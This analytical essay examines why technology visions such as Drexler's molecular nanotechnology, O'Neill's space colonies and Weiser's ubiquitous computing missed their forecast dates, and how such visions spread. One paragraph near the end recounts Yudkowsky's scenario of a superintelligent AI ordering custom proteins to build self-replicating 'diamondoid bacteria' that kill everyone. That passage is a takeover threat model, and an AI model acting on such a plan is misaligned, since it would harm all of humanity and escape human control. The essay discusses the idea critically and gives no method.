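Drexler came to the subject as a futurist rather than a laboratory scientist. As a student at MIT, he was a protégé of the space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, according to *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004). In his first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed to start from biology. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in a specified order. If chemists learned to design proteins, they could make new machines of this kind and use them to position reactive molecules with atomic precision. Those machines could then build better ones from tougher materials. In the abstract, Drexler says that this path exists, but not how long it would take.

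Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) turned the proposal into a vision of the future. It centred on the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, compares to an industrial robot. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to bring them together. An assembler would instead follow a program, holding one reactive molecule at a time and moving it to a chosen spot on the object under construction so that it bonded only there. Drexler later called this approach molecular manufacturing.

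An assembler would have to be fast. In a passage from *Engines* that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler reasoned that its arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move that many times faster, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. Yet even at a million atoms a second, one assembler would need about 19 billion years to put together 12 grams of carbon, which contain 6 × 10²³ atoms.

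Self-replication was the way round this. An assembler made of a billion atoms, working at the same speed, could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number of assemblers after *t* seconds would be

$$N(t) = 2^{t/1000}$$

There would be 69 billion machines after ten hours. After fifty doublings, which take just under fourteen hours, there would be about 10¹⁵, enough to assemble the 12 grams in nine minutes. Since the machines would make one another, they would cost little more than their energy and raw materials.

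Drexler based his expectation of cheap abundance on this arithmetic. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he thought such machines could repair the molecular damage behind disease and ageing, end poverty, and turn grass clippings into fresh beef in a box the size of a microwave oven.

The vision's best-known danger follows from the same equation. If replicators could feed on ordinary matter and nothing stopped them, the descendants of a single one would outweigh the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours. *Engines* called this outcome "grey goo". Real replicators would run short of energy and materials long before then. Drexler also argued that a sensibly designed replicator would need specially prepared chemicals and so could not survive outside the factory, but the image of grey goo became much better known than this qualification.

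*Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, contained calculations for molecular bearings, gears and motors. It also replaced the swarms of free-moving assemblers with a desktop factory in which fixed machines would pass parts to one another. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines". Nothing in the factory design could escape and multiply, but exponential growth was still possible. Drexler expected a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products within hours, and those products could include parts for another factory.

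Many readers missed the change. In a profile from 1999, MIT Technology Review still described both books as depicting self-replicating nanorobots.

Neither book could show when any of this would happen. Drexler worked out what physical law would permit, then argued that people would eventually build it. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson praised the conclusions but pointed out that they were consistent with technology advancing at its current rate for several more centuries before it reached the limits Drexler had described. Computer simulations did not settle the timing either. A 1993 magazine article, preserved by the internet rights group EFF, reported that sceptical chemists accepted that the simulated gears and bearings would work if someone could push the molecules into place.

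### How the word changed its meaning

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous but did not invent it. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces it to the proceedings of a 1974 Japanese industrial conference. By 1992, when Drexler testified to a US Senate subcommittee, he called his subject "molecular nanotechnology". *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) blames scientists and engineers for much of the later confusion, because they used the same word for research that might improve the world and for a project that might completely remake or destroy it.

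The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Clinton announced in 2000, determined which meaning of "nanotechnology" would attract funding. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a planning document had called working "atom by atom, to create large structures" the essence of the field, but once the programme was running, it defined nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Under that definition, a fine powder in a sunscreen could qualify even if nobody had positioned its molecules individually. By 2004 federal agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year, and McCray named stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics as the main products so far.

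Drexler blamed the change on fear. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired magazine that self-replicating machines could run out of control. According to Drexler, whose account Toumey summarises, the programme's leaders worried that the public would turn against them, and responded by saying that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Drexler complained that the programme's organisers invited no speakers on the subject and spent no money on it.

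Joy's article may have hardened attitudes, but the split was older. McCray describes how Mihail Roco, an engineer who became the initiative's chief promoter, set out in the mid-1990s to separate nanotechnology from its more extravagant claims. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had spent about fifteen years distancing himself from Drexler, and had named his laboratory "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". Money probably explains the split better than fear does. Drexler observed that researchers who already worked on coatings, particles and transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology.

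The official programme also made extravagant promises. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey, 2004) quotes government documents predicting invisible aircraft, smokeless industry, and computers millions of times faster than the supercomputers of the day. Science managers forecast a world market of $1 trillion by 2015 and a workforce of two million.

That market forecast has a number and a date, but whether it came true depends on what counts as nanotechnology. The parts of a modern computer chip are small enough to meet the official definition. If the full value of every product with such a chip counts, the forecast easily came true. Works in Progress would exclude all of these products because chip makers still handle atoms in bulk, and by that definition the market in 2015 was close to zero.

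### Could an assembler work?

The chemist Richard Smalley began as an admirer of Drexler and became his most prominent critic. In 1993 he called himself "a fan" and, according to Reason, gave copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University, where he worked. Smalley credited *Engines* with his interest in nanotechnology. In 1985, a year before the book appeared, his group found the form of carbon for which he later shared the Nobel Prize, so Toumey is wrong to suggest that this interest led to the prize.

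Smalley set out his objections in Scientific American in 2001. In December 2003, Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange of letters between him and Drexler.

Smalley called his first objection "fat fingers". When two molecules react, the outcome depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen nearby atoms as well as the two that form the bond. To control the reaction completely, an assembler would have to hold each of these atoms with a separate finger. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they wouldn't all fit in a space about a nanometre across.

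Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom bonded to the tool firmly enough to be carried may not come off where it is needed. This is a chemical version of the sticking problem that Feynman compared to having molasses on one's hands.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes hold whole molecules in the right position, without gripping each atom separately, and ordinary chemical forces make the molecules react. An assembler could work the same way, with tools chosen so that the molecule bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

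Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could carry out precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. The enzymes he had in mind work in water, and living things do not produce steel, silicon chips or lasers. If Drexler's machines needed water, they could make only the kinds of material that life makes. If they didn't, Drexler would have to explain what chemistry they would use.

Drexler answered that the factory in *Nanosystems* was dry, with machines guiding molecules mechanically instead of relying on a liquid to carry them. Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the desired reaction than pushing two people together makes them fall in love. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about runaway machines.

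Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In 1999, before Smalley's article appeared, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two. The tip acted as a single "finger" and released the molecule. But this was one favourable reaction on a metal surface at about −260 °C. Smalley had also asked whether anyone could find enough reliable reactions to build useful products, and Drexler had calculations but no experiment to show that they could.

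The physicist Richard Jones, who also wrote about Toumey's findings in *Was Feynman the founder of nanotechnology?*, raised objections that do not depend on Smalley's argument about fingers. Jones agreed that molecular machines are possible, since every cell is full of them, but he argued that cells use designs suited to conditions at that scale, where surfaces stick together and heat keeps everything shaking. Proteins are soft, fold into shape with the help of random motion, and work by bending. Drexler's machines would be miniature versions of ordinary machines, made of stiff, diamond-like parts that have to resist the shaking.

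Jones therefore asked for answers to some practical questions. Atoms at the surface of a tiny piece of diamond may rearrange themselves and spoil its shape. Friction may produce far more heat than the simulations suggest, because tiny parts have so much surface for their size. The factory needs an almost perfect vacuum, yet it must take in raw material without letting in any stray molecule that could jam it. Nobody had worked out the steps from protein machines in water to diamond machines in a vacuum.

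These objections also weaken the argument from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines can exist, but not that the kind Drexler proposed can. Works in Progress, although sympathetic to him, makes a similar concession about flight. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but aircraft that flap their wings have never worked nearly as well as those with fixed wings and engines.

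In 2006 a National Research Council committee examined molecular manufacturing as part of a review of the national nanotechnology initiative ordered by Congress, and sided with neither camp. By Drexler's account, it found that such systems' error rates, speed and efficiency could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments to test the models. Drexler welcomed this as the first informed judgment in twenty years. The finding undercut officials who had called the idea impossible, but it was equally damaging to forecasts that gave a date, because the committee could hardly say when the machines would arrive if it could not predict whether they would work well.

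### The dates people gave

Drexler disliked predicting when the technology would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing *Engines*, took Drexler's estimate to be under fifty years, or before 2036. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler co-wrote, calls the timetable unpredictable and raises ten, fifty and a hundred years as possibilities.

Drexler gave a more specific answer in 1992, when Senator Al Gore pressed him on how long nanotechnology would take. After some hesitation, he replied that "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications". Two years later, according to the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, he advised people hoping for its benefits to allow twenty years, and people worried about a competitor getting there first to allow ten. Anyone who planned on these figures would have expected large effects by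 about 2014. They were not firm forecasts, though, and "would not be surprising" could describe an event with a probability well below 50%.

Other people gave bolder dates. Elon University's database of old predictions includes one from Wired in 1993 that electronic devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, so that a million of that era's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

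Ray Kurzweil has repeated the forecast more often than anyone. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected demonstrations by 2009 of machines built molecule by molecule, with their own computer controls, and their first use in manufacturing by 2019. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to overcome poverty and disease. In 2005 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear and expected its widespread use in manufacturing by the late 2020s. A year later he endorsed the anniversary edition of *Engines*, writing that its analysis had been confirmed and that Drexler's concept would be fully realised over "the next couple of decades". *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts medical nanorobots in the 2030s.

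| Made in | Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler | Major applications "would not be surprising" | 2007 |
| 1994 | Drexler | Arrival, for planning purposes | 2004 to 2014 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | First use in manufacturing | 2019 |
| 2000 | Joy | Breakthrough leading to assemblers | By 2020 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Advanced nanotechnology appears | 2025 |
| 2013 | James Burke | Most homes have a machine that makes almost anything | 2042 |
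| 2022 | J. Storrs Hall, in Works in Progress | Unfathomably high living standards, given enough urgency | 2032 to 2042 |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Medical nanorobots | 2030s |

The forecasts made between 1992 and 2005 were for ten to twenty years ahead, and none has come true. As those dates passed, newer forecasts again put the technology about ten to twenty years away. In about 2018, James Lewis asked on the Foresight Institute's own website whether the technology always appears to be about twenty years away. Part of the pattern arises because different people made forecasts at different times, each about twenty years ahead. Kurzweil has postponed his own date more slowly, by perhaps ten years between 2005 and 2024.

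Some authors changed their minds about more than the date. Feynman gave up on his idea of mechanical hands that would build ever smaller hands, and Smalley went from admiring Drexler's ideas to opposing them. Drexler dropped the self-replicating assembler in 1992 and, in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing did not require any machine that could replicate out of control. By 2006 he had stopped giving a number of years and wrote only that such abilities might come sooner than most people would expect. He kept his central claim that factories will one day build large products with atomic precision.

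People who repeated the vision often kept its self-replicating machines. The British science historian James Burke predicted in 2013 that kits for a "nano-fabricator" would go on sale around 2040. Because each machine would copy itself, everyone would have one two years later. The machines would use dirt, air, water and a little acetylene gas. Works in Progress also assumed in 2022 that self-replicating machines would make computer chips almost free. Both forecasts were already outdated, since the person who first proposed the design had abandoned it decades earlier.

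Writers on AI risk have also kept the replicator, but as a weapon. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superhuman AI that orders custom proteins from a laboratory and uses them to build "diamondoid bacteria", which multiply on sunlight and air and then kill everyone at once. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, again supposes that a superintelligence could build molecular machines better than those in living cells. Drexler's main reason for dropping the free-living replicator was that a factory doesn't need one, which doesn't apply to someone who wants a weapon. Jones's physical objections still apply. The missed dates of the 2000s and 2010s don't count directly against these scenarios, because they say only that the machines arrive soon after the AI. Drexler himself has since turned to AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*,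 though he is known in that field for a proposal to organise advanced AI as separate services.

### What exists in 2026

The first step of Drexler's plan, designing new proteins, has succeeded. Nobody could do this reliably in 1981, but researchers now do it routinely with AI, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design. Toumey found that Drexler had some direct influence on the field. The protein designer Carl Pabo called him a key source of motivation. However, researchers mostly use designed proteins as drugs, vaccines and enzymes, not as parts for a machine that builds other machines.

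DNA has become a building material as well. Researchers choose sequences that make strands fold and link into a planned shape, a technique called DNA origami. Drexler reported that by 2006 people could design and make a three-dimensional structure of a million atoms in one working day. Since then, laboratories have built rotating DNA motors and DNA boxes that open in response to a signal. These structures are precise but soft, and most need salty water to hold their shape.

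Chemists have also made simple programmable machines. In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecule with an arm that could be switched between two positions, and used it to make any of four versions of a product. It is probably the closest thing yet to an assembler, but it can make only those four versions, and the chemists have to add the ingredients in the right order.

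Probe microscopes come closest to Feynman's idea of arranging atoms one by one. In 2016 a team in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on a copper surface. Researchers in Sydney place phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental parts for quantum computers. The work is slow and mostly confined to flat surfaces, often at very low temperatures. A microscope that placed one atom a second without a mistake would need about 32 years to build a single billion-atom assembler.

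Nobody has combined these abilities into a machine that can follow an arbitrary design, join strong materials in three dimensions and produce useful amounts. Critics were right that Drexler's factory was much further off than fifteen or twenty years, although the early objection that atoms cannot be held in place and moved was wrong.

### Did anyone seriously try?

Defenders of the forecast reply that the national initiative took the name "nanotechnology", spent billions on powders and coatings instead, and discouraged young scientists from working on the original idea. If they are right, the forecast is no more refuted than a forecast of a Moon base whose budget was never approved.

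Direct attempts to develop the forecast technology have been few and small. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about £1.7 million to test proposals for building diamond with a probe microscope. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force, but did not build diamond. The US Department of Energy later ran a modest programme on atomically precise manufacturing, and a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has pursued the same goal with private money. The Foresight Institute helped publish a technical roadmap in 2007, but no government has funded work on the scale it would require.

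Works in Progress argues that a serious effort to develop nanotechnology would be cheap relative to its potential benefit. If nanotechnology had only a 1% chance of doubling world output, bringing it forward by one year would be worth about $1 trillion. The arithmetic is right, since world output is roughly $100 trillion a year, but the 1% is an assumption, and so is the idea that funding could bring nanotechnology forward by a year. With a chance of one in ten million, the same calculation gives $10 million.

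Blaming a lack of funding also conflicts with what advocates said at the time. *Reason* set out Drexler's 1995 argument that the nanotechnology revolution was almost inevitable. He held that many separate routes led to assemblers, including protein design, probe microscopes and self-assembling molecules. Each step would bring its own rewards, so researchers would not need to believe in the final goal to take it. Once they came close, the prize would be too attractive to resist.

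If that had been right, the technology would not have needed a special programme. Governments and companies paid for all three routes, and the early steps brought rewards. But people followed those rewards towards better drugs, vaccines and computer chips, and hardly anyone had a reason to take the next step towards an assembler. Lack of funding therefore leaves open whether Drexler's factory is possible, but it does not excuse the dates, because a forecast of when a machine will exist is also a forecast that someone will pay to build it.

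## How do visions of the future form and spread?

People usually have to promise a new technology before anyone will pay to build it. They can rely largely on a vision to persuade funders, because a vision doesn't require a date or a working machine. Historians and sociologists have studied how particular visions formed, who adopted them, and what their supporters gained in return.

### Where the parts come from

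In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray uses "visioneer", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer", for someone who imagines a technology transforming society, supports the idea with detailed engineering studies, and looks for money and publicity. Visioneers mostly worked outside the normal system of research grants, with help from entrepreneurs, foundations and curious citizens. One of McCray's main examples is the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed colonies in space.

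O'Neill divided his time between Princeton and a particle accelerator at Stanford. He read a lot of science fiction, especially Robert Heinlein's, and in the mid-1960s he tried and failed to join NASA's astronaut programme for scientists. In the autumn of 1969, a few months after the first Moon landing, he asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet like Mars takes a lot of energy, so O'Neill suggested building settlements in open space instead. He then designed sealed, rotating habitats and worked out their structure, energy supply, ecology and cost.

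These designs were meant to address the worries of the day. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, set off a fierce debate about whether people would have to restrict economic and population growth to avoid running out of resources. In response, O'Neill proposed moving people and industry off the planet and beaming solar power back to Earth. He modeled the scenery on coastal California, which he was fond of. One picture from a study he took part in shows the inside of a colony that looks much like San Francisco, with a long suspension bridge over a blue bay.

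Recent progress made the plan look affordable. O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, not much more than the $25 billion NASA had spent on the Apollo programme. But he relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections. Even with his careful engineering, the colony could not be cheap if launches were expensive. NASA was then planning for its space shuttle to fly dozens of times a year, but it flew 135 times in thirty years.

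Borrowing from fiction gives a vision a ready audience, but it also brings in old ideas. In *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, Karpf quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who says that science fiction writers have a financial incentive to fit their readers' existing beliefs, which come from ideas those readers absorbed earlier. Fiction also carries over the social habits of its time. In Real Life's *Same Old*, the communication scholar Sun-ha Hong gives the example of *The Jetsons*, a 1962 cartoon about the year 2062. George Jetson has a flying car and a robot maid, but he still commutes to an office where his boss shouts at him, and his wife is a housewife.

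### How a promise becomes a requirement

In May 1974 O'Neill held a small meeting on space colonies at Princeton. A foundation started by Stewart Brand, a leading figure in California's counterculture, helped pay for the meeting, and the New York Times reported it on the front page. The following summer about thirty scientists, engineers and students studied the idea at Stanford and a nearby NASA centre. O'Neill testified to Congress and appeared on Johnny Carson's television show. By 1980, McCray reports, dozens of groups promoting space travel claimed a combined 40,000 or so members, and two years later they claimed three times as many.

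These supporters wanted different things. Some readers of Brand's magazine imagined rural communes in orbit, and others wanted to get away from government. Jerry Brown, the governor of California, told the state assembly in 1976 that it was entering an era of limits. But a year later, with his state's aerospace industry in mind, he said that for space colonies it was "not a question of whether—only when and how". The idea horrified opponents who favoured small-scale technology.

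Nobody built a colony, but some members of the movement founded private rocket companies. Motor technology from one of these companies eventually went into SpaceShipOne, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004. McCray can trace both the people and the hardware, so this is better evidence of influence than a general claim that O'Neill inspired people. Still, a flight of a few minutes above the atmosphere is a very small part of what O'Neill had described.

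Supporters also carried ideas from one vision to another. Drexler, once O'Neill's research assistant, recruited early members for the Foresight Institute from the space movement. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them, had never explained how the revival would work. In the 1980s they adopted Drexler's molecular machines as the answer and became nanotechnology enthusiasts, although neither cryonics nor nanotechnology could yet do what its supporters hoped.

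Sociologists who study expectations ask what a claim about the future does in the present, whether or not it turns out to be true. The central claim of Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, is that promises turn into requirements. It can happen like this:

1. Researchers say that a technology could reach a certain performance.
2. A funder gives them money on the understanding that they will reach it.
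3. A rival company or country hears about the programme and starts its own to avoid falling behind.
4. The researchers can no longer drop the target without breaking their word to the funder and losing ground to the rival.

Van Lente's examples included the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. By the last step, people may be working towards a target mainly because others are, even if the original reason for choosing it was weak.

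Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise attracts support if it is credible and offers to solve a problem people already consider urgent. In 2004, an American under-secretary of commerce said it would be unethical to halt nanotechnology because it might feed the hungry, make the blind see and lengthen life. A promise this broad is hard to test, but narrower ones do get tested, and their failure can cast doubt on the broader promise they belong to. When gene therapy disappointed, for example, even public authorities began to question what biotechnology as a whole would deliver.

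Who makes the promise also matters. Van Lente and Arie Rip used the term "promise champion" for someone who appears to speak for a technology rather than for their own interests. O'Neill fits this description well because he was a physics professor with no commercial stake in space colonies.

### National visions

Governments can adopt visions too. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of the social life and order that a scientific or technological project is supposed to bring about. People who share the picture believe that they can reach this future and that they ought to. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that such a picture can influence what engineers design, what governments pay for, and who benefits.

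Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American governments presented themselves as responsible regulators who would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean governments presented nuclear power as "atoms for development", a way to build up the nation. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and to the protests that followed. Their liability laws also differed. In 1975 South Korea limited liability for a nuclear accident to the equivalent of $6.2 million. It raised the limit in 1987 and 2001, but both new limits were far below the American total of about $10 billion.

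Because both countries used similar reactors, the technology alone cannot explain why they saw it so differently. It is harder to show that each country's vision of nuclear power caused its policies. South Korea was poor in 1975 and had almost no oil, so it had ordinary economic reasons to want reactors and to keep down the cost of insuring them.

A case from stem cell research is harder to explain by economics alone. In 2005 investigators found that the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had fabricated celebrated results on cloned human embryos. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, nearly 70% of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to do the work. Many people seem to have cared more about the national project than about Hwang, who had discredited it.

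### Demonstrations on film

Films can show a technology working before it works in reality. In *Threshold*, released in September 1981, surgeons give a young woman a permanent artificial heart and she walks out of the hospital. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, calls a device like this a "diegetic prototype", meaning one that exists only in the story's world but works perfectly there. Robert Jarvik, one of eleven doctors who advised the film-makers, had invented a real artificial heart and modelled the film's version on it.

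Jarvik's heart had already worked in animals, so his remaining problem was public fear. Kirby shows how the film addresses that fear. An early patient's body rejects a donated heart, which shows why people need an artificial one. The doctors keep telling the woman she will be the same person afterwards. When the surgeon switches the heart on, the audience hears a faint, reassuring whirr and sees the blood begin to flow.

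In December 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted Jarvik's heart in a living patient, Barney Clark, who died 112 days later without having left the hospital. Surgeons still use complete artificial hearts mainly to keep people alive until a transplant. *Threshold* correctly predicted that surgeons would soon attempt the operation, but overestimated how well it would go. The film may have made the operation more acceptable, but it came out only about a year earlier, when the device was nearly ready, so the operation might well have gone ahead without the film.

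The evidence is better where a film led directly to funding. Kirby reports that *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) and *Minority Report* (2002) brought opportunities for funding and for building real versions of the computer systems they showed. In an article for the Walker Art Center, he calls *Minority Report* the outstanding example of a diegetic prototype. The scientist John Underkoffler designed the system that Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air, and later co-founded a company to sell a real one. The film helped to produce a prototype, but it didn't make gesture control a convenient way to work, and more than twenty years later most people still use a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen.

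### Ubiquitous computing

*Technofutures in Stasis* (Hong, 2021), which draws on the papers of the computer scientist Mark Weiser, gives the most detailed account of a single vision. In the 1990s Weiser was chief technologist at PARC, a Palo Alto research centre owned by the copier company Xerox. PARC had pioneered the windows and icons of the modern personal computer but had become better known for letting other companies profit from them. Weiser's vision, ubiquitous computing, was that computers would become so numerous and fit so well into their surroundings that people would stop noticing them.

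In January 1991 the editor of Scientific American asked PARC for an article that would set an agenda, not a "catalogue of widgets". Weiser's early drafts went into technical detail, such as the data rates of wireless networks and the area each transmitter would cover. Over several months, with comments from colleagues, he cut much of this and wrote a simpler story about the future of computing.

The best-remembered part of Weiser's article imagines a morning in the life of an office worker called Sal. When Sal stirs, her alarm clock asks whether she wants coffee, and it understands only "yes" and "no". One of her windows displays electronic trails of neighbours who have come and gone. Magazines in Japan and France published translations, and within days Bill Gates had recommended the article to Microsoft's executives. By 2021 the article had more than 17,000 citations.

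Hong makes Weiser's published article sound simpler than it was. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) still gave wireless data rates, screen resolutions and the likely weight of a display. Weiser also forecast that by the end of the decade, a screen of 1,000 by 800 pixels would weigh perhaps 100 grams and run for several days on a small battery. A chip performing a billion operations a second might drive the screen using only a few per cent of the power the screen itself used.

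These forecasts were roughly right about the hardware but too early. Desktop processors reached a billion steps a second in 2000, though they used far more power than Weiser had in mind. Tablets with similar screens became popular only after 2010, and their batteries lasted about ten hours. Weiser also warned that software and networks would be harder problems than screens and processors. Readers could have checked these predictions when the decade ended, but not Sal's morning, which had no date.

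The vision was also vague enough to suit many people. In April 1993 Weiser held a workshop on ubiquitous computing and asked the participants to keep diaries. One PARC employee wrote that they still didn't know what ubiquitous computing was, and that much of it seemed possible without any new kind of computer. Another saw the confusion as an advantage and wanted to let the vision "be all things to all people". Hong calls this strategic ambiguity, a term from the study of organisations for vagueness that lets people with different interests support the same project. Paul Dourish, who worked at PARC in the late 1990s, told Hong that the vision was also partly a way to solve a management problem.

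Weiser was more definite when he applied for money. In October 1990 he asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund basic work on ubiquitous computing, and described the end of the project with the words "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." DARPA funded the work. In 1994, after that contract had expired, he applied again and ended with "December 31, 1997. This work ends, the future begins."

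Both times, the future was due to begin a little over three years later. The dates are weaker evidence of a failed forecast than they first appear, since each was just when the grant would end, and the slogan didn't define what would count as the future beginning. But Weiser evidently expected the same promise to work again after the first date had passed.

There were few products to judge the vision by. The Liveboard, an electronic whiteboard for meetings, was the only such device that PARC brought to market in Weiser's lifetime. Its planned companions, a tablet and a smaller one-handed device, remained prototypes. In 1996 Weiser left to found a company to sell such devices, but it found no market, and he returned to PARC a year later. He spent much of the time before his death in 1999 giving talks and interviews, and Hong considers him a clear case of a promise champion.

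Journalists simplified Weiser's ideas further. He drew on philosophy and feminist theory, and in a 1993 talk he rejected the idea of "computers magically meeting our desires". A newspaper had already described his vision as a future in which televisions took spoken orders for pizza and drinks arrived by pneumatic tube. Privacy received little attention from the start. In 1991 a colleague wrote on a draft of the Scientific American article that Weiser needed at least to acknowledge privacy as a major concern. In Hong's view, the final version barely did.

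Judged by his own standards, Weiser foresaw much of the hardware but has so far been wrong about his main point, that computers would stop demanding attention. People now use computers in all three of the sizes he described, from palm-sized to wall-sized. But he thought of the tablet-sized ones as "scrap computers" that would lie around like scrap paper and belong to nobody, and he wrote that one people had to carry from place to place would be a failure. Instead, nearly everyone carries a personal phone and looks at it often.

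### When a forecast helps make itself true

If enough people act on a forecast, they can bring about what it describes. Joly recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. If a published forecast gives the chance of an event as *x*, it remains correct only if *f(x) = x*, where *f(x)* is the actual chance after the public reacts. In a case like the bank's, this equation can have more than one solution. A forecast that convinces depositors the chance of failure is 1% may be correct because few of them withdraw their money, and one that convinces them it is 95% may also be correct because nearly all of them do.

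Chip makers have used this effect deliberately. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, measuring tools and design software at about the same time. If it depends on ten suppliers, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If each supplier invests more because of a shared schedule, and this raises its own chance to 95%, the combined chance becomes 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

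In 1992 the American semiconductor industry began to draw up a roadmap for future chips, and by the end of the decade companies in Europe and Asia had joined. Each edition looked about fifteen years ahead. It listed how small the parts of a chip should be in each year and what equipment that would require, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The promise of smaller chips became a requirement for suppliers, because they could look up what their customers would need and when.

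At first, the industry moved faster than planned. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, but Intel was selling them in 1999. Companies knew their rivals had the same schedule, so they had a reason to beat it.

The roadmap, however, can at most have prolonged Moore's law or sped it up, because Moore described the trend in 1965, 27 years before the industry began planning together. Joly points out that calling the trend a "law" makes the future seem inescapable, even though the trend always depended on people supplying money and effort.

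Agreement also could not overcome every obstacle. The 2001 edition forecast clock speeds of nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but heat limited the fastest desktop chips that year to between 4 and 5 gigahertz. The roadmap also called for factories to start using larger silicon discs, 450 millimetres across, in about 2012. Companies still use 300-millimetre discs, mainly because they could not agree on who should pay the enormous cost of new equipment.

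Visions can also reinforce themselves by diverting resources from alternatives. In Joly's example from farming, research on genetically modified crops drew effort away from ecological methods that might also have brought large benefits. An approach that gets no early funding does not improve, and its poor results then seem to justify the decision not to fund it. The success of the funded approach is therefore weak evidence that it was the better choice.

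### Visions that never spread

Nearly all this research starts with visions that became famous. McCray chose people whose ideas won wide attention, Hong studied one well-known programme, and Kirby acknowledges that he picked his films to best demonstrate his idea. Such cases can show how a vision spread, but not whether simplicity, vagueness or a good champion made it more likely to spread.

Suppose people propose 1,000 visions, 900 vague and 100 precise, and 1% of each kind become famous. Vagueness then has no effect on a vision's chance of becoming famous, but nine of the ten famous visions are vague, so a historian who studies only those ten may conclude that vagueness helps.

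The studies contain a few comparisons with less successful visions. The computer scientist Alan Kay wrote for the same issue of Scientific American as Weiser, and Gates called Kay's article "disappointing" in the memo that recommended Weiser's. The comparison is fair because both articles reached the same readers at the same time, but it reflects only one reader's opinion.

Hong notes in Real Life that by the late 1990s and early 2000s, IBM was promoting "pervasive computing" and Philips "ambient intelligence". Both names are about as vague as Weiser's "ubiquitous computing" and describe much the same future. Vagueness may have helped all three, but it cannot explain why Weiser's version became the landmark, which may have happened simply because it came first.

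In the 1990s Wired magazine published four scenarios of the future together. One, an optimistic story of growth and technological progress called the Long Boom, later got its own feature in the magazine and then a book, while the other three are largely forgotten. Karpf argues that this kind of futurism tends to tell wealthy people what they want to hear, which would have favoured the optimistic scenario. One success among four scenarios is too little evidence to test that explanation, but researchers could test it by taking every proposal a funder received in a given year, rating each for optimism, vagueness and simplicity, and only then checking which ones had spread.

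## Why do visions survive their missed dates?

People still admired molecular factories and space colonies long after the first dates predicted for them had passed. The American futurist Jamais Cascio calls such visions "legacy futures", after legacy software, the old programs a company keeps running because so much else depends on them. A legacy future is no longer a good guide to what is coming, but people still plan around it and compare new ideas with it.

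Sohail Inayatullah, another futurist, uses the term "used future" for a picture of the future that people have adopted from someone else without asking whether it suits them. *Six pillars* (Inayatullah, 2008) includes it among six basic concepts for thinking about the future. One of his examples is Asian cities that repeat a growth pattern that Western cities followed generations ago. A used future can therefore be a bad goal even if it comes true, whereas a legacy future mainly misleads people about what to expect.

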